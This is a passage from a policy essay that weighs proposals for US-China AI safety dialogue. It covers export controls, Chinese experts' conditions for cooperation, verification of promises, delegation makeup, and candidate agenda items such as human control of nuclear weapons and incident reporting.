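McGuire considers three ways the United States could get an effective agreement: let China catch up and hope it behaves well, wait for a disaster to change Beijing's mind, or tighten export controls until China is much further behind. He thinks only the last is responsible. In the meantime, he would limit the dialogue strictly to safety. He accepts that the talks could build relationships and prepare for later negotiations, though he doesn't expect them to change China's views.

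He thinks a larger American lead would make China keener on limits and more likely to keep to them, because its leaders would expect the United States to detect cheating with its superior models and would fear retaliation.

MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue as a negotiation over limits. The disagreement is smaller than they suggest, since McGuire thinks such limits are unattainable for now. All three think safety talks are compatible with tight export controls.

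Chan's account of Chinese thinking is a more serious problem for McGuire. If Chinese companies consider runaway AI a distant danger partly because they lack chips, taking away more chips could make it seem even more distant. McGuire could reply that it is enough for Beijing to fear American AI, but that fear might lead Beijing to start an emergency programme to catch up.

Under Salib's version of pressure, Washington would stop threatening to hold China back once both countries accepted a slower pace. But McGuire doesn't propose relaxing the controls as part of a deal, so China would have less to gain from agreeing under his approach.

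### What Chinese experts ask for

AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views that Chinese experts published around Trump's visit in May. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out three conditions for cooperation:

- **Reciprocity.** Both sides would share incident reports and methods for testing models. China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US".
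- **Bounded scope.** The talks would cover serious dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. Governments should not use AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services.
- **Openness.** Poorer countries must have a part in global rules, which should not belong to a club of a few powers.

Xiao likewise called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested technical exchanges on safety testing and joint or parallel exercises. Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the Lima sentence by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed rules, but he thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic.

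These conditions respond to a fear that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster gave that warning, The Korea Times reports. In July, Xi repeated his usual call for human control of AI and also criticized "overstretching the national security concept".

The conditions are reasonable for a country that expects its rival to write the rules, but China has to reciprocate too. If half its leading developers publish no safety results, its delegates will need to bring unpublished information. A good test of Beijing's intentions would be whether its delegates share Chinese test methods and accounts of Chinese incidents, or only ask about American ones.

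Openness is also hard to reconcile with a two-country dialogue. In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing, incident reports between governments and a possible UN body to verify compliance. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), neither the United States nor China signed.

In December, senior Chinese scientists at the Hong Kong forum rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow frontier AI. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount," the Free Press Journal reports. Gong Ke said that evidence and market forces should determine the pace of development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation, and called for mandatory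 incident reporting.

Gao would, however, restrict systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Amodei has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which could cover some of the same systems. Amodei would slow a whole line of research, while Gao would restrict only systems with particular abilities. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, pointed out that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, which is a weakness in waiting for those abilities to appear.

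China is drafting a comprehensive AI law. If the law restricts the systems Gao described, supporters of negotiated limits would have their first good evidence that Beijing might discuss a similar restriction with Washington.

### Does talking cost anything?

MacCarthy and Schonander think their proposed exchange would have little downside because neither government would have to give anything up in return. Kimmel, who also favours talks, concedes that long negotiations can delay policy changes and that both governments may want to look responsible while doing nothing.

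Comparing the dates of American restrictions with the dates of meetings would help show whether talks delay restrictions. The Shenzhen summit didn't stop the chip rule of 16 November, but one case isn't enough. Historians would also need to know which measures officials had ready during 2026, whether they held any back to protect a meeting, and whether Chinese developers used anything from a technical exchange to build more capable models.

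Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* argues that having too little contact is also harmful. Its author, Robert Wright, doubts that narrow deals between hostile countries will be enough as AI advances. He wants deep economic, cultural and scientific ties, which he thinks would produce "organic transparency" in addition to the transparency that formal agreements provide. Scientists who work together would presumably notice things that inspectors hadn't thought to ask about. Such ties would also give each country more chances to take the other's technology, so his proposal is the hardest to reconcile with McGuire's.

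### Does pressure make Beijing more willing?

Several years of export controls have not stopped Chinese models from catching up with American ones on benchmarks. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 15% behind their American rivals early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek's September release, according to China Daily. Mallaby supported the controls in January 2023 because he expected them to create a big American lead, but by 2026 he was arguing in The Wire China that they had failed.

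McGuire responds that loopholes have kept the controls from working fully. Test scores are also an incomplete measure, because a gap in scores shrinks when a test becomes too easy for every model, and scores don't show how many copies of a model each country can run.

The November rule on rented chips is a partial test of McGuire's argument, because it closes one of the loopholes he complained about. For him to be right, the gap would have to widen and Beijing would then have to offer something on safety that it had previously refused. If the gap widened but Chinese delegates demanded chips before discussing anything else, pressure would be blocking the talks. If Chinese models kept catching up, the United States would not have the lead his plan depends on.

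### Are promises worth having if nobody can check them?

The Lima sentence on nuclear decisions is the main example on both sides of this argument. Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, a column from January 2026, says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. On this account, China gave up no weapon by agreeing to it with the United States, but did risk exposing a difference with its partner Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies.

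MacCarthy and Schonander take the sentence as a model for a different reason: neither government had to rely on the other to keep its word. Kimmel is more sceptical of promises in general and cites the 2015 pledge against stealing trade secrets. That pledge depended on a hacker's intent, and neither government trusted the other to judge it.

An unverified promise is fairly safe when a government would gain little by breaking it, as with a promise not to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. It is dangerous when secret cheating could bring a large advantage, as with a limit on AI training. R Street's warning applies to the training limit but not to the nuclear promise.

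The best evidence that such a promise matters would be a change in what a government does at home, such as a military order issued after Shenzhen that lists the decisions requiring a person's approval. If neither military changes its orders, training or software, the Shenzhen understanding probably describes what both were already doing.

### Who should attend?

MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation. They say that if China sends a politician with real authority, the United States should send an official of equal rank and still bring its specialists.

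R Street objects to putting the US Treasury in charge because it sees no reason for a finance ministry to set technical norms for AI. It also fears that officials used to trade deals will want binding commitments to announce at a summit. That did not happen in September, when the statements contained no limits or targets. Chan nonetheless gives a reason to keep powerful officials involved, telling the Brookings event that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before they can engage.

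The newsletter writer Bill Bishop tries to combine the two in his *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with OpenAI's Astra model. Bessent and He Lifeng would lead, and Kratsios's White House science office would coordinate much of the technical work. The delegations would meet every three months, preferably in Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. Bishop doubts politics will allow this arrangement. His agenda is also very broad, ranging from nuclear command to jobs and financial stability, so the working groups might struggle to finish anything.

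Knight and Singer suggest including researchers who are outside government but close to it, such as those at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. They also suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute talk to each country separately when relations are bad. Kimmel would ask companies and scientists for public comments before the talks, as the US government did for its new trade board with China.

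### What could go on the agenda?

Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 topics from 1 to 5 for how feasible progress was and how much it would matter. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in Track 2 meetings. The former officials scored only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

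When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the survey's top topics were nuclear risk, misuse by non-state actors, biosecurity controls on models, and AI help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The survey was very small and drew largely on Kimmel's contacts, but its results overlap with Chinese experts' proposals.

| Agenda item | Some of its supporters | What they have yet to settle |
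|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists, especially for biological weapons and cyberattacks | McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander, Tsinghua CISS | How much technical detail to share |
| Warnings about incidents | R Street Institute, Chan, Cai, Gong | Whether reporting should be compulsory |
| Methods for testing models | Knight and Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander, Cai, Xiao | Whether companies must pass the tests before release |
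| Shared definitions | Knight and Singer, Xiao, Gong | Which risks and accidents to define first |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Kimmel's panel, Sun, Cai | Whether to cover early warning and advice to leaders |

Perry World House started a project in November 2026 to find further measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and Washington might both accept.

McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander, Kimmel and Sun would all keep export controls out of the safety talks. McGuire wants this so that Washington stays free to tighten the controls, while MacCarthy and Schonander want it so that the talks survive whatever Washington decides about the controls.

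The two governments could begin Chan's "selective sharing" of incidents with cases already in the news and decide on detailed reporting rules later. Sheehan wanted the November session to produce a regular dialogue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible.
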